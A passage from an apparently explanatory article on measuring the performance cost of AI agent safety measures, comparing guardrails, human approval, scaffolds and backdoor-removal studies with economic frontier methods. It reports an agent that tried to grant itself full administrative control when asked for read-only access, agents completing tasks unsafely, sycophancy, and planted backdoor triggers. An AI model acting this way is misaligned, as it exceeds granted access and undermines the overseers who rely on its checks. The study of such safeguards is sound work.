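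Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment offers little direct support for this advice, because people caught little of what the check missed. The advice makes sense if people look harder at a few important changes than at a long series of routine prompts, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Retuning thresholds and messages

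Sending people fewer prompts is the obvious way to retune human approval, but that alone would probably leave most of the 75-point gap between people and the automated check, because testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The wording of an automated guardrail's messages can matter as much as its threshold. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that use a language model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. The strictest version blocks an action it predicts to be risky, explains the problem and makes the agent propose another. With this guardrail, the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.1 out of 100 for safety and 82.4 for task completion on simulated digital workflows.

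The researchers then kept the guardrail's verdicts but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text and removed its advice. Completion fell by 10.5 points, close to the 11 points of inefficiency in the invented example at the start, where the guardrail refused commands without saying why. The safety score rose by 3.5 points, so the badly worded version isn't strictly dominated.

The safety score may be higher only because an agent that gets less done breaks fewer rules. When the researchers reversed the guardrail's predictions, so that it tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, the safety score rose to 90.1 while completion fell to 13.7. Anyone who retunes a guardrail therefore has to check both scores.

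The agent's own instructions need the same attention. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, gave the same agent terminal tasks divided into one to ten sub-goals. The pass rate rose as the number of sub-goals increased to six, then fell. On one task, the agent succeeded with an outline of just the first three steps, but with the full ten-step procedure it kept revising its early decisions and never finished.

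More guidance can also make an agent less truthful. In a chart-reading test, Wang and colleagues added instructions that didn't fit the evidence in the chart, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 20% to nearly 90%. With instructions that did fit, the rate stayed near 35% however many instructions there were. These experiments don't measure safety, but they suggest that when a guardrail comes with a long procedure, the company should test the procedure without the guardrail, because the procedure may be causing the agent to fail tasks.

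### Replacing one component

Zhao and colleagues make their predictions using the method of SafePred, the guardrail that did so badly in the *DreamGuard* experiment. A weak predicting model could explain such a result. To check this, the researchers kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and changed only the predicting model.

| Predicting model | Safety: no guardrail | Safety: strict guardrail | Completion: no guardrail | Completion: strict guardrail |
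|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.8 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 82.3 |

The guardrail raised safety and lowered completion with all three predictors, and the paper concludes that the trade-off doesn't come from one particular predictor. However, the size of the completion loss is uncertain. The three baselines have no guardrail and so use no predictions, which means they should be repeat runs of the same agent. Their completion scores still differ by 1.2 points, and the losses of 1.1 to 2.5 points are not much larger. The baselines' safety scores differ by 2 points, so the 8.3-point gain with Qwen as the predictor is more convincing than the gains of 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other two.

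In other cases, a replacement removes the loss completely. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested ways to repair answers that fail a responsible-AI check, which scores each answer on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and fairness. Three of these (transparency, accountability and inclusivity) fail in most answers and are hard to fix by rewriting, so the table also shows results for the other five. A separate model rated the usefulness of the 426 repaired answers from 1 to 5.

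| Repair method | Pass on all eight qualities | Pass on the five fixable ones | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Original model rewrites, with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Safety-tuned model rewrites, with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The answers had an average usefulness of 4.70 before any repair, so rewriting by the safety-tuned model reduced it by 22.3%. Usefulness doesn't fall when the original model does the rewriting. A company that needs 85% of answers to pass on the five fixable qualities can therefore avoid the loss by changing the rewriter. If it needs 95%, only the safety-tuned model qualifies among the three methods, and the loss may be a real trade-off or a sign that nobody has built a better rewriter. The same system judges the answers and supplies the feedback for rewriting them, so the pass rates may partly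 reflect how well a rewriter fits that system's scoring.

Sometimes the scaffold is the component to replace. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to agents in seven scaffolds, using five models. Each agent had to find an issue in a code repository, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. The researchers then inspected the repository instead of relying on the agent's report.

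With only ordinary command-line tools, the median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in the scaffold with the lowest median and 410,797 in the one with the highest, 28 times as many. The mix of models differed between scaffolds, and the higher figure comes from only two runs. But token use typically differed by a factor of only 1.5 between repeated runs of the same configuration, and by 5.4 at most. For one small model, token use varied by a factor of 139 across scaffolds and tool interfaces, although the model completed the job at both extremes.

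By comparison, the strict predictive guardrail multiplied token use by 6.3 on digital workflows and by 3.2 on household tasks. If the guarded and unguarded agents use different scaffolds, that difference could easily account for more of the gap in token use than the guardrail does.

An independent rebuild can also help distinguish a bad design from a bad implementation. Two of the seven scaffolds, pi and Tau, follow the same minimal design, but different people wrote them in different programming languages. Their median token counts were within about 12% of each other, so their low token use probably comes from the design. If two teams separately built the same oversight design and both agents could no longer complete the same tasks, careless coding would be an unlikely explanation.

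### Repeating the comparison with other models

Zhao and colleagues tested the strict predictive guardrail with four models. The table shows how much each score changed compared with no guardrail. In the household tasks, a run counts as a safe success only if the agent finishes the job and passes every safety check.

| Model | Digital workflows: safety | Digital workflows: completion | Household tasks: safe success |
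|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |

On digital workflows, the guardrail raised safety for every model, but completion fell by anywhere from zero to more than eight points. On household tasks, safe success improved for only one model. A weaker version, in which the agent can ask for a prediction and then ignore it, lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM on digital workflows. Making more use of predictions therefore doesn't reliably improve safety, and the exchange rate between safety and completion measured with one model is a poor guide to the rate for another.

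Changing the model can also reverse the ranking of two safeguards. In their agent experiment, Verma and colleagues ran 400 scenarios with each of four models under four conditions. One safeguard reads the agent's text and stops its actions if the text looks unsafe. Another examines each proposed action before it runs, and a variant of it also lets the agent revise its plan after a block. The table gives the rate of unsafe actions.

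| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Agent's text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Proposed action | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Proposed action, with revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Action checks work better than text checks for three models and worse for Claude. The paper's explanation is that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't take the action either, so its text is a good guide to what it will do. A company that had tested only Claude might have dismissed action checks as badly designed.

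Neither check measurably reduced task completion, which was 70.2% with no check, 70.8% with the action check and 71.3% when the agent could also revise its plan. (A figure caption in the same paper puts completion at 34–38%, but also calls the rate stable.) All the published percentages are consistent with 150 harmless scenarios per model, or 600 runs per condition. If that is right and the conditions are treated as independent, the margin of error on a change in completion is about 5 points. The result rules out a loss near 22%, but an action check could still lose a few tasks per hundred that this experiment would not detect.

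When a loss recurs with several models, the cause probably isn't any one model. It could still be a flaw in the oversight that affects every agent, such as an error message that none of them can interpret. Someone has to look at the tasks to check.

### Reading the lost tasks

In the imaginary coding study, the guarded agent completed 138 of the 200 harmless tasks. Suppose an unrestricted agent with the same model completes 160. The guarded agent lost 30 tasks that the unrestricted one completed and gained 8 that the unrestricted one failed. Someone reads the logs of the 30 lost tasks and sorts the tasks as follows.

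| What happened (invented numbers) | Tasks | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocked a harmless command | 12 | A more accurate check |
| The guardrail rightly blocked a dangerous command, and the agent gave up although a safe route existed | 9 | A clearer message or a better scaffold |
| The guardrail blocked nothing, and the agent failed anyway | 4 | None; probably chance |
| The task needed the forbidden action | 5 | None under the current rule |

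The before-and-after difference is 22 tasks, or 11 points, but only five tasks clearly had to fail under the rule. That is 2.5 points.

The company can test whether a block caused a failure by restoring the repository, allowing the blocked command and letting the agent continue. If the agent still fails, the block wasn't the reason. Each replay needs several attempts because agents vary from run to run. A skilled person can test whether the task needed the forbidden action by attempting it under the same rule. A safe solution proves that the action was unnecessary, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it was needed, because someone else might find a way.

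In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, someone asked the agent for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to create a role with full administrative control before the automated check stopped it. A much narrower role would have been enough, so a block like this needn't lose any useful work. A blocked agent might try something equally dangerous instead. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, agents revised their plans 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe action, though with so few cases the true rate of switching could be as high as 9%.

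No guardrail separates dangerous commands from harmless ones perfectly, so if the company lowers the threshold to save the 12 wrongly blocked tasks, some dangerous commands will get through too. Those tasks count as inefficiency only if a better check could allow them while still catching as many dangerous commands. The five tasks that needed the forbidden action are a trade-off under the present rule, but a different rule might allow them and be just as safe. In the shared-cache task, for example, it would be enough to protect the files in use.

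Reading logs also reveals faults in the test equipment. In one configuration tested by Alier Forment and colleagues, the tool server started with the name of its password instead of the password, so the code-hosting service refused every request. The agent completed part of the job at an ordinary-looking cost, and the run looked like evidence against the tool protocol. The only mention of the fault was in the agent's closing message. After the researchers corrected it, the configuration completed the job three times out of three, and the share of spending wasted on failed runs with that protocol fell from above 40% to 12.9%. A guardrail with a similar fault could easily be mistaken for one that gives up a lot of capability for safety.

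### Leibenstein, Stigler and unmeasured benefits

A configuration that fails all these tests may still provide something the study didn't measure. Economists have argued about this problem since the 1960s. Standard theory held that firms always produce as cheaply as they can, so waste could arise only from how markets divide resources between them. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that far more waste occurs inside firms. Nearly all the estimates he collected put the losses from monopoly and tariffs at no more than 1% of national product. By contrast, visiting advisers had often helped firms cut costs by more than 25% without additional capital, through simple changes such as a new factory layout or a different method of pay.

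Leibenstein's most vivid example was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, workers at one had produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. Then the worse refinery got new managers and began to improve rapidly with the same workforce. Leibenstein called the missing factor X-efficiency because it included more than motivation. He acknowledged that his evidence was "spotty" and that the firms might not be typical.

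The economist George Stigler replied in 1976 that economists should do without the concept of X-inefficiency. According to *What is X efficiency?*, he argued that differences in information, problems in contracts between owners and managers, and many other factors can explain why costs differ, and that economists should look for these before calling the difference waste. Leibenstein (1978) answered in *X-Inefficiency Xists* that Stigler's case ultimately rested on nonscientific appeals. Neither side had decisive evidence. Perelman (2011) noted in *Retrospectives* that Stigler had not disproved X-inefficiency, and the economist Roger Frantz agreed on this point in a letter to the same journal.

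Like Du's comparison of language-model prices, the scaffold comparison may leave out part of what people pay for. People buy large general-purpose scaffolds for open-ended work. Such a scaffold seems to waste most of its tokens on a six-step job, but a test with one narrow task doesn't measure what it could do on other tasks.

Human approval could have hidden benefits of the same sort. It leaves a record of who authorised each change, and it might prevent a rare disaster that no test covers. To assess such a claim, the company should name the benefit and check whether the better-scoring configuration also provides it. An automated check can log every decision, so the need for a record doesn't justify human approval on its own, but a regulation that requires a named person to sign off on each change would.

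Protection against rare harm is much harder to assess. Suppose an oversight mechanism loses 5% of a company's 10,000 tasks a year, and each lost task is worth $40. The yearly loss is $20,000. If a disaster would cost $2 million, the mechanism breaks even by preventing one disaster every hundred years, or one per million tasks. No affordable test could detect such a small effect, so a low measured efficiency doesn't prove that the mechanism is wasteful.

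The same arithmetic would justify almost any safeguard, however, so people who defend a safeguard this way need some evidence that it could stop the disaster. The evidence for approving every command is poor, because the testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands and stopped only six that the automated check had allowed. Stigler's objection is more persuasive for a mechanism that works differently from the alternatives, such as a sandbox that keeps important files out of reach even when every other check fails.

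### Regressing inefficiency on features

When there are many configurations, researchers often look for the causes of inefficiency in two steps. They estimate each unit's inefficiency with FDH or DEA, then regress the estimates on features of the units. For agents, the features might include whether a person approves commands, whether refusals come with an explanation, and which scaffold the agent uses. A positive coefficient on human approval would seem to show that companies do a poor job of building configurations with human approval.

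Simar and Wilson explain that this second-stage regression is meaningful only under a condition called separability. Let Ψ be the set of all attainable combinations of inputs and outputs, and let Ψ(z) be the set attainable by units with feature z. Separability requires

**Ψ(z) = Ψ for every z**

The feature may affect how close units come to the frontier, but it must not move the frontier. The invented example below shows what happens when it does. Its six configurations are equally safe and use equal resources.

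| Configurations | Tasks completed | Average inefficiency, shared frontier | Average inefficiency, separate frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without human approval | 80%, 76%, 70% | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| With human approval | 70%, 66%, 60% | 14.7 points | 4.7 points |

In a regression on the shared-frontier scores, approval adds 10 points of inefficiency. Yet within each group the configurations are equally well built, and the whole difference is in the frontiers. The coefficient is the same whether or not the company can drop approval, so it doesn't show whether the 10 points are avoidable. If the company can drop approval, it can avoid them, because configurations without approval are just as safe. If the law requires approval, the 10 points are due to the requirement, and no configuration with approval has reached 80% so far.

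Researchers can test for separability by splitting the sample at random, as in the convexity test, and using the shared frontier for one part and separate frontiers for the other. Simar and Wilson report that the test often rejects separability. When it does so for a yes-or-no feature, researchers can draw a frontier for each group, merging groups that are too small. Even when separability holds, the ordinary standard errors from a second-stage regression are wrong, because the scores are biased estimates that converge slowly.

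Few agent studies will have enough configurations for any of this. A researcher who suspects that unexplained refusals are causing tasks to fail can instead add explanations to the same configuration and rerun the same tasks. A regression is still useful for choosing which feature to change first.

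## Stating what the estimate shows about alignment taxes

Once a company has fixed its badly built configurations, any loss that remains along the frontier may be an alignment tax. But people use that phrase for several kinds of loss, and a frontier of deployment configurations can measure only some of them.

### Four kinds of tax

The idea of an alignment tax seems to have begun as a concern about time. An EA Forum entry lists a 2017 article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. By 2021, papers on language models were using the phrase for the capability that models lose in alignment training.

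Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development expense and delay before release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date. For agents, it helps to split lost performance further into losses caused by training and losses caused by deployment.

| Kind of tax | Can a configuration frontier measure it? |
|---|---|
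| Capability lost in training | Only if the model is available both with and without the training |
| Performance lost in deployment | Yes, as the frontier cost |
| Extra money, computing or delay per task | Yes, by holding performance and safety fixed and measuring the extra resources |
| Slower or more expensive development | No, because developers pay it before there is anything to test |

The costs in the last row can be large. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The alignment process also took about nine months the first time. A comparison of finished agents would not include this expense or time.

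Leike also suggests converting lost performance into money by measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs to regain its old score. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This method works only where more computing can recover the loss. It doesn't work when a task requires a forbidden command, because the agent can't finish the task however many times it tries.

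LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one (F(s) = F₀ on the frontier), so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all performance (F(s) = 0).

*The case for a negative alignment tax* speculates that alignment might make a system more capable. Before-and-after comparisons sometimes show such a gain. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without the alignment training. But the alignment tax measured on the frontier can't be negative, because someone who cares nothing for safety can use the aligned model too. A negative before-and-after difference means the unaligned model wasn't the best unrestricted option.

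### Fixing the safety level

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the training tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This doesn't measure how safe the model became, so a training method that makes a model much safer may look worse than one that changes nothing, which has a tax of zero.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) avoids this problem by first fixing a safety target, such as an attack success rate of at most 10%. The alignment burden is whatever it takes to bring a model from a stated starting point to that target. Researchers can measure the burden as failures that need correcting, training effort, or lost capability. Canale identifies lost capability with the alignment tax, and it is the closest counterpart in training to the frontier cost F₀ − F(s). The proposed protocol also limits how often the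 model may refuse harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would meet the target.

Canale's main question is whether the burden grows faster than the model. For a model of size N, the hypothesis is

**B(N) = a · N^α**

The burden grows more slowly than model size if α is below 1, but takes a growing share of any budget proportional to size if α is above 1. Canale estimated α for the computing used in correction, from public data on small Pythia text classifiers and from new training runs on Qwen2.5 models. The intervals in the table allow for the number of analyses in each study.

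| Correction | Model sizes (parameters) | Estimated α | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks on a spam classifier | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| False answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
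| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | 0.5 to 14 billion | No estimate | |

The first three burdens grow more slowly than model size over the range tested. The largest spam classifier has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much computation to reach the target. The data are inconclusive for sycophancy and for the backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular phrase sets off.

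These exponents measure the effort of correction, so they don't show how much capability the models lost. A correction could take little computing and still lower performance, or take a lot without lowering it. In the Qwen runs, a correction counted only if the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within two points of where it started, which limits the loss but doesn't estimate it.

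The choice of target can change the result even for the same models. The largest Qwen model started with 12% false answers and the smallest with 53%, so the larger models were already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The 0.09 differs slightly from the table because Canale used a simpler method to read both targets in this check.) The exponent for risky dispositions, whose starting rate hardly depends on model size, barely changed.

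### Why the estimate is an upper limit

Suppose a company has decided which unrestricted agent to compare against, and that agent's performance is F₀. Let Y be the performance of the best configuration anyone has tested at safety level s. The true frontier is at least as high as Y, so

**F₀ − F(s) ≤ F₀ − Y**

Apart from chance variation, the observed loss is therefore an upper limit on the necessary loss. Someone may build a better safe configuration, which would lower the limit.

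The argument fails if the baseline could improve as well. Let g₀ be the amount by which the best possible unrestricted agent beats the best one tested, and let g(s) be the same gap at safety level s. Then

**true cost = estimated cost + g₀ − g(s)**

If the baseline is fixed, g₀ is zero and the estimate can only be too high. Otherwise, it can be too high or too low. In the *DreamGuard* experiment, the estimated alignment tax of 3.85 points would double if a better scaffold let only the undefended agent complete two more cases, but it would not change if the scaffold helped both agents equally.

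A company deciding whether to restrict the agent it already runs can treat that agent's performance as a fixed baseline. A researcher who wants to know how much capability agents in general lose to safety measures can't, and has to argue whether the baseline or the guarded agent has more room to improve. Developers have probably worked harder and for longer on making agents capable than on making guarded agents capable, which suggests that g(s) is usually the larger gap. But a guardrail developer may have tuned the guarded agent more carefully in its own comparison.

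Random variation also weakens the limit. The interval for the *DreamGuard* estimate extended to about 14 points, so it would be wrong to state the limit as "at most 3.85 points" even with a fixed baseline.

A new defence may lower the limit on one set of tasks and leave it unchanged on another. *AIRGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks whether an agent has the authority for each action. On the DTAP-150 benchmark, the guard kept more benign utility than the other external defences in the comparison. On AgentTrap, MELON, an older defence, sometimes kept slightly more.

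Testing more configurations cannot establish a lower limit above zero on the alignment tax, because the next one might close the gap. Such a limit requires an argument about the tasks themselves. In the imaginary coding study, for example, five tasks needed the forbidden action, which sets a lower limit of 2.5 points on the tax of that rule, but not on the tax of reaching the same safety level.

### Reducing the tax

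Christiano distinguished between persuading people to accept an alignment tax and reducing it. Shah and colleagues mostly pursue reduction. Where a design choice trades safety against performance, they want researchers to expand the Pareto frontier, usually by improving the performance of a safe design. They also urge measuring the trade-off in a setting as close as possible to real deployment, because a developer often has to pick a single design.

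Shah and colleagues don't expect every alignment tax to become small. Some proposed agents deliberately optimise less strongly, for example by choosing at random among their better options instead of taking the best one. Shah and colleagues expect this approach to restrict planning so uniformly that it won't be worth the lost performance.

Their discussion of readable reasoning shows why improving safe designs may not be enough. Models that write out their reasoning currently perform better and are easier to oversee, so requiring it reduces performance little, if at all. But models might gain a lot from reasoning in a form that people can't read. The tax on readable reasoning would then rise even if models that reason readably performed as well as before, because the best unrestricted performance would have improved.

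### Agents too unsafe to deploy

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* denies that safety and utility are opposed, because it counts only agents that a regulated enterprise would deploy. It argues that preventing catastrophic failures through governance lets companies use agents in more places, which increases the useful work the agents do.

CaMeL completes 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The estimate predicts that wider deployment would more than make up for this loss of utility.

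If useful work is the number of deployments times the completion rate, CaMeL's 77% completion rate, compared with 84% without it, breaks even when deployments increase by 84/77 − 1, or about 9%. That seems a small increase to expect from a defence that rules out a whole class of attack. But whether it happens depends on how companies behave, and a frontier measures performance within a deployment. CaMeL still loses seven points there, so its figures are evidence of a small trade-off rather than none.

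The premise that companies won't deploy unsafe agents holds better in some fields than in others. *ANI-Gamut* treats any collateral damage to a computer network as a bar to deployment, and finds no agent close to passing. Under that rule, raising an agent's task completion from 95% to 97% adds almost no value if it still breaks other services. The rule is the benchmark designers' judgement, though a plausible one for networks. The premise holds less well in coding, where companies already use agents under manual approval, even though testers in Anthropic's permission study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

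Companies may also fail to notice that an agent is unsafe if they check only whether it finishes its work. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 pairings of a model with a scaffold on workspace tasks that contained risks, and 97.4% of the unsafe runs still met the test's criteria for completing the task. Agents completed the task in 93.7% of all runs, but completed it safely in only 27.5%. An unrestricted baseline therefore scores much higher if unsafe completions count as performance.

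The same choice can make a trade-off appear or disappear. In *OSGuard* (2026), an agent that operates a computer attempted tasks with added hazards. Without a guardrail, it reached the goal every time, safely in 62.2% of runs and unsafely in the rest. The guardrail left safe success at 62.2%, cut unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3% and stopped the agent in the remaining 4.4%. Performance is therefore unchanged if only safe completions count, but falls by 4.4 points if all completions count. Both results depend on very few runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped two others, one unsafe and one that would have succeeded safely. Scoring performance on separate harmless tasks, as in the imaginary coding study, avoids having to decide whether unsafe completions count.

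### Spending more on the few dangerous actions

A heavy safety cost per action need not be a heavy cost overall. If a share p of actions gets treatment that costs k times as much as normal, total cost rises by

**p × (k − 1)**

Using ten times the compute on 1% of actions adds 9% to the total, and using a hundred times the compute on 0.1% adds 9.9%. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* includes a similar case, in which a model makes four attempts instead of one on 10% of its tasks. The essay puts the tax at 40%, but the extra compute is 30%, because the model would have made the first attempt anyway.

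This arithmetic assumes that the company can tell which actions are dangerous. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous and a check catches 89% of them, as Anthropic's did in the permission study, but also flags 5% of harmless actions. The check flags 5.8% of all actions, and treating those at ten times the normal cost raises the total cost by 53%, compared with 9% if it flagged exactly the dangerous ones. The 11% of dangerous actions that the check misses still get only ordinary treatment. To keep the increase below 20%, the check would have to flag fewer than about 1.3% of harmless actions.

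Delays from human approval are also more widespread than its financial costs. If a coding task takes 50 commands and each has an independent 1% chance of needing human approval, about 40% of tasks will have to wait for a person at least once.

Reserving the most burdensome checks for dangerous actions works better when the company arranges the work so that those actions are easy to recognise. If the agent can change the production database only through one tool, the company can apply the checks to that tool instead of guessing from the text of each command whether it is dangerous. An attacker then can't avoid the checks by making a request look routine. Researchers don't need a special estimator for this selective arrangement, because they can run it on the same tasks as any other deployment configuration and see where it lies relative to the frontier.

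The tolerable tax depends on how the AI system is used. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch easily. For AI systems that do alignment research, he considers a tenfold or even hundredfold tax potentially acceptable. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax raises the figure to only 11%.

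### Why a tax needs a date

Economists use the Malmquist index to separate two reasons why a producer improves over time. It may have caught up with the best producers, or the best producers may have moved ahead and taken the frontier with them. Let E₁ be a configuration's efficiency against last year's frontier, meaning its performance divided by the best attainable with the same safety and resources, and let E₂ be its efficiency against this year's. For an old and a new version of the company's agent,

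**catching up = E₂(new) / E₁(old)**

**frontier shift = √( E₁(new)/E₂(new) × E₁(old)/E₂(old) )**

The index is the product of the two. The ratios under the square root measure how far the frontier has moved, one from the new agent's position and the other from the old agent's. They are equal if safety and resources haven't changed. Simar and Wilson define productivity indices by allowing every observation to be scaled up or down. That makes no sense for success rates, so the version here holds safety and resources fixed.

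The following numbers are invented.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted agent | 80% | 90% |
| Best agent at 90% safety | 74% | 80% |
| Company's own agent at 90% safety | 66% | 70% |
| Frontier cost of 90% safety | 6 points | 10 points |

The company's agent improved by a factor of 70/66, or 1.06. The frontier shifted by a factor of 80/74, or 1.08, so the catch-up factor is 0.98, which means the agent got better but fell slightly further behind the best. Every kind of agent improved over the year, but the unrestricted ones improved more, so the tax rose from 6 to 10 points. Last year's figure of 6 points is therefore out of date, and worse safeguards did not cause the increase.

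Du calculated the index for the prices of language models, with quality as the output.

| Period | Catching up | Frontier shift | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 0.733 | 2.909 | 2.132 |
| Early 2024 to late 2024 | 0.994 | 4.133 | 4.107 |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.035 | 1.000 | 1.035 |

Multiplying these figures together implies that the frontier moved by a factor of 12 while efficiency relative to it fell by about a quarter. Du describes the frontier shift as the main driver in every period, but in the last period the shift was exactly 1, so all of the small gain came from catching up. The data don't measure safety, and the crude quality score discussed earlier is a problem here too, but they suggest how quickly a frontier in this industry can go out of date. Simar and Wilson report that statistical inference now extends to Malmquist indices and their two parts,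 so a study with enough configurations could put intervals on all three columns.

### Applying the estimate elsewhere

A benchmark can miss hazards that are ordinary in deployment. *OSGuard* built its hazardous tasks by making small changes to the surroundings of tasks the agent could already complete, and more than a third of runs on the changed tasks were unsafe. A frontier estimated on the original tasks would not have shown this.

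Attackers adapt to defences, so a safety score against a fixed set of attacks is usually too high. In the Pythia data, models trained against a weak attack never met the 10% target when tested against a stronger one, whose lowest success rates were 15% to 35%. An agent with a measured safety of 90% may therefore be much less safe than that, in which case the measured loss is the loss at the lower safety level. The loss at a true 90% could be much larger.

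The backdoor experiments also suggest that the tax for a danger testers already know about is a poor guide to the tax for one they don't know about. When Canale gave the defender the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The backdoor was in a part of the model that safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it harder to remove.

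Extrapolating to stronger models is risky even when the trend looks smooth. Canale proves that if the total burden is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, a curve fitted to small models underestimates the burden for large ones. Suppose correcting two risks takes 9√N and N^1.5 units of computing. As N goes from 1 to 10, the total rises from 10 to 60, an exponent of 0.78. That exponent predicts 361 units at N = 100, but the true total is 1,090, because the second risk now accounts for most of it. In the Qwen data, an exploratory fit puts the local exponent for risky dispositions at about 0.99 for the largest model, compared with 0.48 over the whole range. The data stop at 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. Neither study checked whether the models behaved differently because they recognised a test, and stronger models may be better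 at recognising one.

### What a supported claim looks like

Suppose the company from the imaginary coding study finishes its work in December 2026. It caps resources at $3.00 and 2.5 reviewer minutes per task, chooses its best configurations in a screening round, and scores them on 200 new harmless tasks, each run four times. The best unrestricted agent completes 80% of them. The agent with the second-model guardrail completes 76%, and 57 of its 60 trap tasks end safely. With the variances assumed in the planning example, the 4-point difference in completion rates has a standard error of 2.1 points.

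| Supported claim | Overclaimed version |
|---|---|
| In December 2026, with one dated version of one model working alone on our routine maintenance tasks, the best tested configuration that met our 90% safety requirement completed 4 points fewer harmless tasks than the best unrestricted one (95% interval −0.2 to 8.2). Both had the same tuning budget and used at most $3.00 and 2.5 reviewer minutes per task. We estimated the frontier by FDH. Safety is the share of trap tasks that ended without significant or severe harm, 57 of 60 here, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of 88%. | Making coding agents safe costs 4% of their performance. |

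The short version leaves out the safety level, the tasks and the date, and implies that the loss is unavoidable. It also gives percentage points as per cent, although a fall from 80% to 76% is 4 points and a relative loss of 5%. If there is room for only one sentence, the company could write that meeting its 90% requirement in December 2026 lowered performance on its maintenance tasks by at most about 8 percentage points, compared with the best unrestricted agent it had tested.
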